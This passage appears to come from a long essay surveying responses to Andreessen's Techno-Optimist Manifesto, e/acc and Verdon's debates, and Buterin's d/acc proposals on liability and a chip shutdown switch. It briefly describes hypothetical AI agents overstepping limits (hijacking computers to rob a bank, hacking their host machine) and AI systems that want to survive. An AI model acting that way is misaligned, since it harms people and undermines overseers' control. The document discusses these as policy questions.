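The figure also doesn't show how the 98% is divided among consumers. In the example, a builder who buys a hundred tools saves a hundred times as much as a householder who buys one, and someone who buys none saves nothing. The figure divides the gains only between sellers and buyers, so it doesn't count workers separately. If the company cut its costs by dismissing staff, some of its customers' gains came from wages those workers lost, and the figure doesn't show whether they found other jobs.

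Even 2% can be a great deal of money in a few hands. If AI created $50 trillion of value and one company kept 2%, it would have $1 trillion. The rest, spread evenly over eight billion people, would come to about $6,000 each. Everybody would be richer, but the company's owners would have gained far more power than anyone else.

Like Andreessen, *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018), a report on technology and jobs, says that productivity growth used to raise wages and living standards, but it argues that this link has broken. It attributes much of the inequality that now accompanies new technology to intellectual property law, and so recommends shorter patents and copyrights, along with a return to full employment as a goal of US policy. Lecture slides published by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, chart the earnings of Americans by level of education from 1963 to 2017, with the comment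 that the picture "does not look too good either". The chart adjusts for prices, so Andreessen could not reply that cheaper goods made up for poor pay.

Such trends do not prove that technology caused them, since trade and government policy also affect wages. Andreessen is right that wages have risen enormously over the 300 years he cites, but a worker who loses her occupation at 45 needs the gains to arrive within a decade or two.

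### Optimism with conditions

In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, Gary Marcus describes himself as a techno-optimist who has founded two AI companies. He complains that Andreessen cites dozens of allies and nobody who disagrees, and leaves out the Chernobyl disaster and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Marcus thinks an optimist should look for a technology's risks and work on them. His best example is aviation, where strict airworthiness rules have made flying remarkably safe without preventing cheap mass travel. He overstates his case when he says the manifesto cites no empirical study, since Nordhaus's estimate comes from one.

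Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compared the manifesto with other writing by powerful people in AI. He analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. He labelled sentences that expressed excessive trust in technology, contradicted it, or responded to worries about AI. To score a text, he counted each kind of sentence per thousand words, gave some kinds double weight, and subtracted the critical total from the trusting one.

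Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy scored as heavily critical, while both of Andreessen's texts were extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm. Five of the seven writers became more enthusiastic over time. In 13 texts the writer acknowledged risks, but always went on to justify them or offer a solution that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina found that the manifesto was the only text with no acknowledgement of concerns, and that it had the most dismissive language.

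Part of this result comes from the scoring method. A writer who rebuts a worry about AI scores as more trusting even if the rebuttal is correct, and a proposal for a technical fix counts double. Andreessen also concedes at least once that machines have a downside, calling it "undoubtedly true" that they take some choices away from people, though he then says that abundance more than makes up for this. But the concession takes up only a sentence or two in 5,200 words and hardly changes the overall picture.

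The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto and then gave his own version of its central idea in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He separates the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered from the belief that new technology will make life better. People can hold either belief passively, expecting it to come true whatever anyone does, or actively, expecting this only if people choose the right policies. Smith holds both beliefs, with reservations, and mostly in the active form.

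Smith bases his argument about discovery on the same fact as Andreessen's remark about philanthropy. Most of the benefit of an invention goes to people who did not pay for it, which economists call a positive externality. Smith infers that companies invest too little in research, and that governments should make up the difference with grants, tax credits and patents. A project that costs $5 million and would be worth $100 million to society is a bad investment for a company that can keep only 2% of the value. Nordhaus's estimate, which Andreessen uses to praise markets, therefore also supports public spending.

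Smith thinks technology usually improves life because it gives people more choices, and he believes people should have as many as possible. He calls this belief a moral intuition that he cannot prove. He admits that societies sometimes choose badly, and says that China's digital surveillance challenges his optimism. He also worries about animals, which have no say in what humans choose.

Smith removes several items from Andreessen's list of enemies. Government money helped to produce the internet and the Covid vaccines, and large corporations with little competition produced the transistor and much of the research behind generative AI. A competent bureaucracy could approve building projects faster than the American system, in which opponents can delay a project in court for years. Smith also considers sustainability part of techno-optimism. He imagines a small group of people who live off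 fruit trees and learn to cook the seeds, which feeds them better until no new trees grow. They could go back to eating only the fruit, but he would rather they learned to plant some of the seeds.

Smith makes society responsible for spreading the benefits widely, and notes that factory work became tolerable only after many years of labour regulation. He also says that inventors put power in society's hands rather than their own. This is true of a discovery that anyone can copy, but less true of a company that runs an AI model on its own computers and decides who may use it and on what terms.

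Dave Karpf, who writes the newsletter The Future, Now and Then, replied that Smith is really a pragmatist. Karpf is not a techno-optimist, but he agreed with both of Smith's active beliefs. He showed that a pessimist could express the first equally well as a complaint that governments have let public research funding decline, and the second as a Luddite demand for policies that share the gains. In Karpf's account, the Luddites did not reject technological progress. He would happily work with pragmatists, whether optimistic or pessimistic. He thinks the division that matters is between pragmatists and ideologues, and he considers Andreessen an ideologue for claiming that the techno-capital machine will improve everyone's life if regulators, journalists and safety staff stay out of the way.

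Karpf tested this on a case from that week, in which California had ordered Cruise, a self-driving car company, to stop operating in the state. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian and driven another 20 feet, and Karpf reported that the company had then lied to regulators. He expected Smith to want consequences severe enough to deter other companies. He thought Andreessen would blame the regulators more than the company, for delaying a technology that could save lives. Karpf concluded that Andreessen's optimism is a political project to shield investors and entrepreneurs from democratic accountability.

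Karpf was guessing at Andreessen's reaction, and corruption is on Andreessen's own list of enemies. But the case exposes a gap in market discipline, because the pedestrian was not a customer, and even passengers could not have judged Cruise's safety if the company had succeeded in misleading the state. Karpf is also right that Smith's conditions remove much of what is distinctive in the manifesto. Karpf and Smith's remaining disagreement is about mood. Smith welcomes an "uncompromising blast" of enthusiasm as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s, and thinks paying for research will take political will. Karpf thinks the same enthusiasm helps people like Andreessen escape scrutiny.

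Andreessen discussed the manifesto with his business partner Ben Horowitz five days after publishing it, in a podcast that their firm announced as *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). They took questions from listeners on X and talked about how technology could improve the quality of life and help marginalised communities. The conversation took place too early to be a reply to Karpf. The firm reissued it on 1 January 2026 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* and invited listeners to read the full manifesto, so Andreessen appears to stand by it.

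### Democracy, families and the purpose of growth

Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, suspects that self-interest explains the manifesto. She observes that Silicon Valley's philosophies all suit people who are becoming very rich, and asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one and concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible. She thinks Andreessen wants to return to a time when the public revered technology founders and he faced few obstacles to enormous profits. His firm has since opposed AI bills, and he has put money into elections. A motive does not make an argument false, and he could reply that he invests in technology because he believes in it. But it gives readers a reason to ask for evidence where he offers only a statement of belief.

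Mike Brock, a former technology executive, goes much further in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, calling the manifesto a digital form of fascism in which a self-selected elite decides humanity's future and treats dissent as an obstacle. He argues that liberal democracy is compatible with rapid invention so long as technology remains subject to democratic accountability, ethical oversight and people's consent.

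Brock weakens his case by attributing to the manifesto three sentences that do not appear in it. Andreessen does adapt a passage by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped write the Fascist Manifesto, and names him as a patron saint. But Andreessen also calls for strong liberal democracies, defends free speech, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open, none of which fits the charge of fascism. Brock's narrower point about oversight is harder to answer, because Andreessen gives voters no part in deciding how companies develop or use technology. He mentions politics as one of the things that abundance will make room for.

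Robert Bellafiore examined a similar hope in *Accelerating to Where?*, his New Atlantis review of a book by James Pethokoukis, another enthusiast for growth. Enlightenment thinkers expected trade to soften religious hatreds, since people who profit from each other have a reason to set their quarrels aside. Pethokoukis expects something similar from technology. Bellafiore objects that people disagree about ends as well as means, and that inventions such as mass surveillance and artificial wombs give them more to disagree about. The objection applies to Andreessen too. He admires President Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear power stations, but before these could bring abundance, people would have to settle where to build each one, who would live near it and where to put its waste.

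*The False Promise of the Techno-Optimist*, published in The American Mind, the magazine of the conservative think tank the Claremont Institute, makes a different complaint from the right. It faults Andreessen for never defining technology, which allows him to praise nuclear power and pass over nuclear missiles and addictive apps. Like Noah Smith, it also disputes his picture of entrepreneurs and investors as the source of progress, because government research produced the internet, the microchip and satellites. Andreessen helped to write Mosaic, an early web browser, at a state university's supercomputing centre.

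Yuval Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, is the most sympathetic of the conservative critics. He welcomes Andreessen's attack on despair and finds him unusually humble for a technologist, though he calls the line about murder "embarrassing moral imbecility". His main objection is that Andreessen starts from technology rather than people. Andreessen expects abundance to lead to larger populations, but Levin thinks this gets cause and effect backwards, since people build for the future when they care about those who will live in it, and technology cannot sustain growth for generations without new workers and customers. He argues that a society most needs to build families and communities, and that on rare occasions this will mean slowing a technology down.

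The evidence on births partly supports Levin. As Smith observes in his defence of techno-optimism, people have chosen to have fewer children as technology has progressed. Andreessen does not explain why much greater wealth would reverse this trend. Levin, however, does not say who should decide when a technology has to slow down.

The most complete alternative comes from O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who reject Andreessen's starting point. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they use the manifesto to summarise what accelerationists believe. They find its "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology, and say that it neglects social innovation. They argue that efforts to align AI with human values will not work if companies build AI in an economy that pursues endless growth at the expense of those values. They want rich countries to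 aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits, and to that end propose caps on resource use, collective ownership of the main AI laboratories, and citizens' assemblies on AI policy.

This programme covers both the society O'Neill and colleagues want and who would control AI within it, though they say little about how a government would take the laboratories from their present owners. They share the manifesto's worry that a basic income could leave people without a purpose, and would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee jobs in areas such as education, mental health and environmental repair.

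They also have evidence that should trouble anyone who, like Andreessen, wants people to take pride in their work. They compared 417 occupations using two sets of estimates of how easily machines could do each job. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, which account for large language models, that pattern weakens or reverses, and the exposed occupations include teaching and therapy. Exposure does not mean that a job will disappear, but the jobs at risk may no longer be mainly those that people would be glad to give up.

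O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could one day do the calculations needed to run an economy without market prices. That would answer only part of Hayek's objection as Andreessen presents it. If the important knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, a more powerful central computer would still have to get it from them, through either prices or the public deliberation that O'Neill and colleagues prefer.

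## The naming of "Beff Jezos" and the debates that followed, 2023–2024

On 1 December 2023 Forbes reported that Beff Jezos, the best-known voice of e/acc, was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had left Google and founded an AI hardware company called Extropic. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver analysed recordings of both voices and confirmed the match. Forbes said naming him was in the public interest. Verdon admitted he was Jezos, and the next day posted a photograph of himself under his real name.

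Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal, his home city, and then quantum information at the University of Waterloo. At Google he helped write TensorFlow Quantum, a program for machine learning on quantum computers. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he also led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. In 2022 he and Trevor McCourt founded Extropic. Ordinary chips use energy to hold each bit at a definite 0 or 1, whereas Extropic's chips let bits fluctuate with controlled probabilities. Verdon hopes this will make AI far more energy-efficient. Extropic announced $14.1 million of investment in the same month as the Forbes article.

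### For and against a pseudonym

Some of Verdon's opponents were as angry with Forbes as his supporters were. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the policies Jezos promoted are likely to kill everyone, but he condemned the magazine in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) and wrote that he had not seen anyone defend it. He sees nothing wrong with a pseudonym that builds its own reputation. Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires, and the blogger Scott Alexander were furious. Alexander had taken down his own site in 2020 because the New York Times planned to print his surname. One of Verdon's first interviews under his own name, *Who is Beff Jezos*, included a segment on why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous.

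Verdon defended pseudonyms to the podcaster Lex Fridman on 29 December, and a summary by TFTC quotes him as calling them "very crucial" to an efficient marketplace of ideas. He had given a more concrete reason in the Twitter conversation with Andreessen in March 2023, when he described e/acc as a revolt by talented engineers crushed by bureaucracy at big technology companies. An engineer who mocks his employer's caution under his own name may lose his job. A pseudonym also makes readers judge an argument without knowing its author's rank.

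But Verdon had become his own boss in 2022, and from then on his secrecy hid a financial interest from his audience. In the March conversation he warned that effective altruists were looking for points in the chip supply chain where they could impose controls. He said he wanted to develop hardware that did not depend on that chain, and that people had a responsibility to pack computing power more densely and spread its ownership. As the founder of a new chip company, he could expect to profit if listeners agreed, but according to the informal transcript by diyhpl.us, he did not mention Extropic. His arguments may have been sound, but listeners had no chance to allow for his interest, the way they could with a mining executive praising coal.

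Forbes could have withheld Jezos's real name and reported only that he ran an AI hardware start-up. Readers would have known most of what they needed to judge his motives, though they would have had to trust the magazine. The case for printing the name rests on his influence. Several leading investors had adopted the e/acc label, and that December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, mentioned the movement when she warned against a "move fast and break things" approach to AI.

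### A movement without members

E/acc has no membership list, officers or statutes, so anyone can add the label to a Twitter profile and nobody can make them remove it. Solana wrote that e/acc is "not even a movement", just a funny pro-technology meme. Mowshowitz called this gaslighting, because memes do not write manifestos or demand that people declare which side they are on. One of his readers replied that groups of people who share a meme do these things all the time.

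The reader has a point about the word, but Solana's description lets supporters tell a critic who quotes the founding notes that he has missed the joke, and a critic who laughs at the notes that he has not understood the physics. Bayeslord had already said that being hard to read protected e/acc from attack.

The label also covers people who disagree about whether humans need to survive. Mowshowitz cites surveys in which perhaps 15% of people willing to use the label endorsed the view he attributes to Verdon, that it would be fine for AI to replace humanity. It would be unfair to attribute that view to Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, just because "e/acc" appears beside his name. When Andreessen asked what might turn the quarrel over AI violent, bayeslord, a founder of e/acc, disavowed "any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc". Unlike a party leader, though,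 bayeslord had no power to expel anyone who ignored this.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor, a description that fits individuals and companies within e/acc but not the movement as a whole. Critics can hold Verdon accountable for what he has published under either name, Extropic for meeting its contracts and obeying the law, and an investor for the election campaigns he funds. Mowshowitz advised the movement's more moderate supporters to drop the label and state their own positions with their reasons, which would also give critics specific claims to question.

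### Friendly and less friendly questions

All the leading participants in the March 2023 conversation were sympathetic to e/acc. When Verdon conceded that letting people try many different things brings "more potential for downside", adding that it also brings more potential for upside, nobody asked him who would suffer the downside.

The speakers were much more interested in their opponents' accountability. Andreessen feared that a "priestly class of intellectuals" would work out the best path for civilisation and use state power to impose it. He cited Lenin, who by his account spent decades writing articles that nobody read, until the German government sent him back to Russia with money and a complete ideology. He concluded that people should beware of scribblers with a large, cohesive philosophy, and of governments that back them. The warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to the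 accelerationist movement, which derives its philosophy from thermodynamics and has allies in government.

Bayeslord argued for spreading power over AI by releasing models widely. If companies keep their best models to themselves, he said, the gap between those models and everyone else's tools grows, and so does the reward for building a powerful model to misuse it. He thought wide release would let everyone's abilities rise together and give society time to adapt. Verdon expected competition to spread power in the same way. He thought millions of developers would beat 200 researchers in San Francisco, and that users would leave OpenAI once it raised its prices, much as he thought viewers were tiring of Netflix.

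Once Verdon began appearing under his own name, interviewers put the critics' questions to him. In February 2024, Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, interviewed him for nearly two hours in an episode titled *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*. The hosts spent six and a half minutes on whether e/acc forgets the bottom half of society, then raised the objection that cancer also grows. They spent about four minutes on AI regulation.

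Verdon still chose his questioners. Mowshowitz reports that he pulled out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and turned down the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, accusing Patel of wanting to promote worthless crypto tokens. Patel then offered to stream the debate live without a moderator, and Verdon declined again. But he did keep a promise to debate Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture and a harsh critic of accelerationism.

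### Three hours with Connor Leahy

ML Street Talk published the debate in February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon avoided a direct answer for some time, then accepted that some technologies might have to be, according to one viewer's running notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. They spent about 15 minutes on the question before moving on to leaded petrol.

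Leahy then turned to a device that could collapse the "false vacuum". Physicists cannot rule out that empty space could drop into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Leahy asked whether someone who discovered how to trigger this should hide the method, and what everyone else should do. Verdon countered by asking, what if there were dangerous aliens? His example is as far-fetched as Leahy's, but his point is fair, because a civilisation that renounces powerful technology may be unable to defend itself.

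Leahy and Verdon next disagreed about growth. Leahy argued that someone who pursues growth above all else will end up sacrificing everything else, and said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship. In the viewer's reconstruction, Verdon replied that evolution had programmed people to like friendship, and Leahy accused him of confusing facts with values. The accusation is correct if Verdon meant that friendship therefore matters less than growth, but not if he was only explaining where the feeling comes from.

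After an hour they reached AI. Leahy asked whether the blueprints of an F-16 fighter should be open to everyone, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. He later explained that he asks conditional questions to find out what a disagreement is about. If an opponent agrees that a truly dangerous AI should not be open to all, they can usefully argue about whether AI is that dangerous, but if the opponent would release it regardless, no evidence about the danger will change his mind. The viewer's notes record no direct answer from Verdon, and the conversation moved on to whether attack or defence has the advantage.

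Whether bayeslord's plan for spreading models widely succeeds depends on the balance between attack and defence. A reader of the viewer's notes gave the example of a lethal virus. Making genetic material is cheap and easy with current technology, while a hospital needs a great deal of labour and equipment to save one patient. Even if everyone had an AI that was equally good at both tasks, attackers would still have the advantage. Machine guns favour the defender, because a government can buy a hundred for every one that a criminal can.

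About an hour and a half into the debate, Verdon said that e/acc aims to maximise free energy, and Leahy asked whether it should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum. The viewer thought this was bad faith. A reader disagreed, because Verdon bases his ethics on equations, which make no exceptions for extreme cases. Verdon could reply that nobody would be able to capture and use the energy released by such a collapse. He gave a better answer elsewhere in the debate when, as Mowshowitz noted in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, he briefly admitted that free energy and growth are not the only things he ultimately values. Once he admits this, he has to say what else he values and how much growth he would give up for it.

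The longest part of the debate, 36 minutes, was about institutions and regulation. Leahy said his main concern was the "stewardship of technology" in general, with AI as the most pressing case, and that 50 years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He did not trust existing institutions to handle anything so powerful, and recalled that twice during the Cold War only one person had prevented a nuclear launch. Verdon warned against excessive legislation and central control. He wanted people to be free to build things or to go and live in the woods. Leahy replied that libertarians are like house cats, dependent on a system they neither understand nor appreciate.

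Near the end, Leahy argued that if people keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, they will eventually "roll death". Suppose each powerful new invention carries a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving a hundred of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving five hundred is below 1%. But if people learned enough from each invention to halve the risk from the next, their chance of surviving all of them would be about 98%, however many there were. Leahy's conclusion depends on whether people learn to reduce the risk quickly enough.

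Verdon agreed that people should work on policy and improve institutions, but thought it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be, and how anyone would know. Verdon said only that he did not think it was now, and Leahy shouted that Verdon had no plan.

The viewer took Verdon's side. He compared an AI catastrophe to overpopulation on Mars, a problem people can deal with if it ever comes up. One reader replied that humanity was already sending everyone to Mars without checking whether there was any oxygen. Unlike Verdon, though, the viewer named a warning sign. If an AI trained to collect diamonds in Minecraft instead hacked the machine it was running on, he would want developers to slow down and find out why. Others can hold him to that, but they can't hold Verdon to a promise to act later, because Verdon didn't say what would count as later or who would decide.

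Leahy's case had gaps as well. He wanted stewardship but trusted none of the institutions that might provide it. The viewer complained that he kept assuming AI could kill everyone instead of arguing that it could, and Mowshowitz thought Verdon had asked Leahy some excellent questions that nobody has good answers to.

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Verdon said e/acc supporters wanted only something reasonable, then made a much stronger claim a few minutes later. Mowshowitz described three versions of Jezos: a reasonable one he could happily work with, a bolder one who got carried away with physics, and one who insults people on Twitter but did not appear in the debate.

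Verdon soon called Leahy a grandstander and accused him of calling for violence. Leahy had been explaining that a society must limit competition, and that people can argue with words because the state restrains those who would use force. His example was crude enough that even one of his defenders thought it could sound like a veiled threat. Mowshowitz checked the context and concluded that Leahy had made a tactical mistake but threatened nobody.

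A public debate is a weak forum for accountability. Leahy could ask questions and the audience could judge the answers, but Verdon was free to stay away, and a poor answer could do no more than damage his reputation somewhat. It may not have done even that. One reader thought Verdon's arguments were bad but still believed he had won, because he was more skilled than Leahy at adversarial debate.

### A corrective to pessimism

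Nadia Asparouhova's essay for The New Atlantis is more sympathetic, treating e/acc as a welcome corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. She concedes that its supporters may not yet be sure what they want, but says they know they oppose AI safety and effective altruism.

Verdon had described his purpose in much the same way in March 2023. He said that talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and that he had heard of some who took their own lives. He wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity" that would encourage people to build things and support one another. Judged by that aim, e/acc hardly needs a social programme, since its supporters can help a despairing engineer by persuading him to go back to work, without describing an ideal society. The lack of a programme is harder to excuse in supporters who want to shape national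 policy, as several do.

Some critics also doubt that e/acc works as a corrective. Fortune (2023) quotes the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who called this kind of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". He expected its contempt for so much of society to turn people against growth. Mowshowitz feared the same backlash. He argued that e/acc was insulting its natural allies, because almost everyone he knows who worries about AI strongly supports nuclear power and most other technology. He also quoted a prediction that the movement would be gone by the end of 2024, which proved wrong.

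### The same questions in 2026

In July 2026 Verdon told Manifold that when he came to the San Francisco area, every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab", and he had wanted to provide a counterweight. He said he now hoped for a synthesis and was happy to debate anyone. That year he also debated Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

He now argued that people who dwell on a disaster make it more likely, an effect he called hyperstition, and he advised those who fear AI to stop thinking about it. A laboratory that studies deadly viruses to prevent a pandemic may let one escape. He thought Anthropic had similarly brought trouble on itself by training its models to find weaknesses in computer security. Research that involves making something dangerous does carry this risk, but worrying about a harm can also prevent it. Governments banned leaded petrol, which he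 had discussed with Leahy two years earlier, because scientists had worried about lead and measured its effects on people.

Verdon added that current AI systems have little interest in their own survival, though developers could build systems that want to survive. In that case, he said, people who wanted to unplug the machines and bomb data centres would bring about the war they feared. Therefore, besides wanting machines that serve human aims, he wants human culture to make room for them. Leahy would presumably ask who should decide whether to build machines that want to survive, and Verdon again did not say who should.

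He still thought power should be spread widely. He urged people who want a good future to contribute to open-source projects or join the weaker laboratories, so that no company gets far ahead. He called open source imperfect, and opposed any merger between the state and the AI companies. As a warning, he said Anthropic had lost control of its own model, which had been used in warfare against the company's wishes and was no longer available to its other customers. He blamed this on the concentration of AI power in one company, and thought it would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had equally capable models. He also said he was aligned with the Trump administration and that its AI policy had been good so far. Yet in his example the threat to Anthropic's control came from that administration, and a few more strong competitors would not have given Anthropic or the public any say over how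 the government used AI.

Hsu asked Verdon to describe the future he most wanted to avoid. He imagined a world government that takes over the leading laboratories and convinces people that they are not responsible enough to have AI. Its single AI understands the public so well that it can manufacture consent for anything, and democracy becomes an illusion. Verdon said he would rather die than let that happen. In the future he wants, people live very long lives, settle Mars, move much of their computing into orbit around the sun and deflect asteroids. AI makes every organisation more efficient, and the quality of life rises "universally". He explained in some detail who would rule the future he feared and how, but said only that power would be decentralised in the one he wants. He did not explain how the gains would reach people who own none of the machines.

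## Defensive acceleration: Vitalik Buterin's alternative and his 2026 debate with Verdon

Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023, a month after it came out, with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that technology has made life enormously better and that delaying it by even a decade does great harm. But he credited deliberate human effort with solving the problems that technology brings. The ozone layer is recovering because governments acted on agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate had drawn engineers and public money to the problem. He did not think an inexorable "techno-capital machine" would have achieved either.

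Buterin therefore wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He calls his programme d/acc, in which the d stands mainly for "defensive" but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to accelerate technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that help attackers or centralise control. Effective altruists already discussed a similar policy under the name differential technology development, and Nick Bostrom, whose later paper on surveillance alarmed bayeslord, described it in 2002. So d/acc gives an accelerationist name to an idea from e/acc's opponents. Buterin thought this might make the idea more popular, because AI developers could keep building, though more selectively, whereas telling them to stop leaves them with nothing to do.

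### Technologies that favour defence

Most technologies help both attackers and defenders, so what matters is which side gains more when both have them. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in a room but is almost useless to someone who wants to start an epidemic.

Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defence. He thinks free government flourishes where people can easily defend themselves, as the Swiss could behind their mountains. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that people on the open steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Where defence is hard, people either live with constant attacks or submit to a protector, who may never give up power. The history is only suggestive, since the sea that protected Britain from invasion also helped it rule much of the world. But the argument explains why he treats defence and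 decentralisation as one programme.

Buterin sorts defence into four kinds. Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as the Starlink satellites that helped keep Ukraine online during the war. Biological defence includes vaccines with published recipes, which local clinics could make themselves. In the digital world, he separates threats by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with threats where everyone agrees, such as a thief breaking into an online account. One of his favourite tools for it is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove she is a citizen of a country without revealing which one. Information defence deals with threats where people agree less readily, such as a misleading post. Here he admires Community Notes, the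 system on X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of the correction.

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines how these defences might work together in a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If the filters halve this to 1.5, and 60% of infected people then take precautions that stop them passing the virus on, the figure falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies away without anyone having to order a lockdown.

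The story shows more of ordinary life than the founding notes of e/acc do. Its main character has an immune condition, and the AI on her own device picks restaurants with safe air. Buterin also suggests ways for people to share in decisions, including pol.is, software that finds points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree. He says much less about wages, or about who would own the machines that produce most of the wealth.

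### The fear of concentrated power

A dictator needs officials to watch the population and soldiers willing to fire on it, and sometimes they refuse. Buterin fears that AI will remove this check. In 2023 OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he worried that similar technology would let 500 officials, or even a board of five, control a country. If AI interpreted surveillance footage, opponents might have nowhere to regroup, and the regime could last forever.

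Buterin applies the same suspicion to people who mean well. OpenAI had given a non-profit board the power to dismiss its chief executive, partly as a check on a company with dangerous technology. Days before he published his essay, the board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Buterin called the board "undemocratic and unaccountable" because its members had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves. In Bovens's terms, the board could hold Altman to account without having to answer to anyone itself.

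Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media. Each asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let a single group, such as a company, a government or an international body, have exclusive access to it for those ten years. Delay won every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. People who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust central authority more than most, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do suggest that many enthusiasts for decentralised technology would accept a long delay to avoid a monopoly.

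Verdon's remedy for concentrated power is competition between many AIs. Buterin doubts that a balance would last, because he has seen how hard it is to maintain one. Ethereum's developers want several independently written programs to run the network, so that none controls more than half of it. One program, Prysm, nevertheless reached a share of over 70%, which fell below 45% only after a deliberate effort to reduce it. If AIs could improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead before anyone could organise such an effort.

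Buterin thinks that even a stable balance between superhuman AIs would leave humans as "pets". He hopes to avoid this by developing AI as a set of tools that people control, then connecting it more and more closely to human brains. He accepts that this could end with people running their minds on computers. Powerful people might get these enhancements first, so he wants an open-source movement rather than private companies to take the lead.

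### Suing for damages

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that an AI able to kill everyone might arrive before anyone had built the defences, and might not allow a second attempt. By contrast, people had years to work on smog and the hole in the ozone layer. He conceded that he had made only vague appeals against building risky forms of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). In 2025 he set out what regulation he would support if superintelligence could be five years away.

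His first proposal was liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or failed to prevent. Suppose a haulage firm tells an AI agent to recover a debt. The agent takes over a university's badly protected computers, uses them to break into a bank and does $100 million of damage. The bank could sue the haulage firm as the user, the online service that offered the agent as the deployer, or the laboratory that trained the model as the developer. The injured party would start the process rather than an official.

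Buterin wants users to bear most of the liability, because they decide what the AI is for. A user who has to pay for an agent's mistakes will want one that keeps checking what she intends. That demand would encourage developers to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant piloted robots of science fiction, and discourage them from building independent artificial beings. User liability would also give companies less reason to spy on their customers or keep their models secret.

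However, users may not have enough money to cover the damage. Suppose the haulage firm is worth $2 million and has a 1% chance of causing the accident. For $50,000 it could halve the risk, which would prevent $500,000 of expected damage. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so halving the risk is worth only $10,000 to it, and it has no financial reason to spend the $50,000. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is worth suing, and that such customers would press developers for safe products. He accepts that this is only a partial answer, so he would make deployers and developers liable too.

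Liability is harder to apply to open models, which anyone can download and alter. Buterin suggests a "tax" on control. People could build things they do not control, but the law could require those who keep control to use perhaps 20% of it for public purposes. Taken literally, this would let a company escape its duties by releasing a dangerous model to everyone. Buterin thinks the most powerful models will probably stay closed. If so, few companies would use this loophole, but a single release might be enough to cause serious harm.

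Buterin also suggests making the university in the example liable, because an AI could take over its equipment. This would give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. But it could also ruin a small clinic that reasonable precautions could not have protected, unless courts excused owners who had taken proper care. He warns against imposing liability everywhere, since fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

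A lawsuit meets Bovens's definition of accountability, and people who were never customers can bring one. But Buterin thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the most likely culprits are armed forces, which governments tend to exempt from safety rules.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Governments might do this by making owners register their hardware and checking where it is. Buterin also describes a more elaborate method, in which manufacturers would build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones. The hardware would stop running unless it received digital signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

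The same three signatures would work on every device, so the signatories could not switch off one country's machines while leaving another's running, or quietly exempt an army. Buterin contrasts this with American export controls on chips, which rest on trusting only one's own side. He expects the weekly signature to be so annoying that people would resist extending the scheme to home computers.

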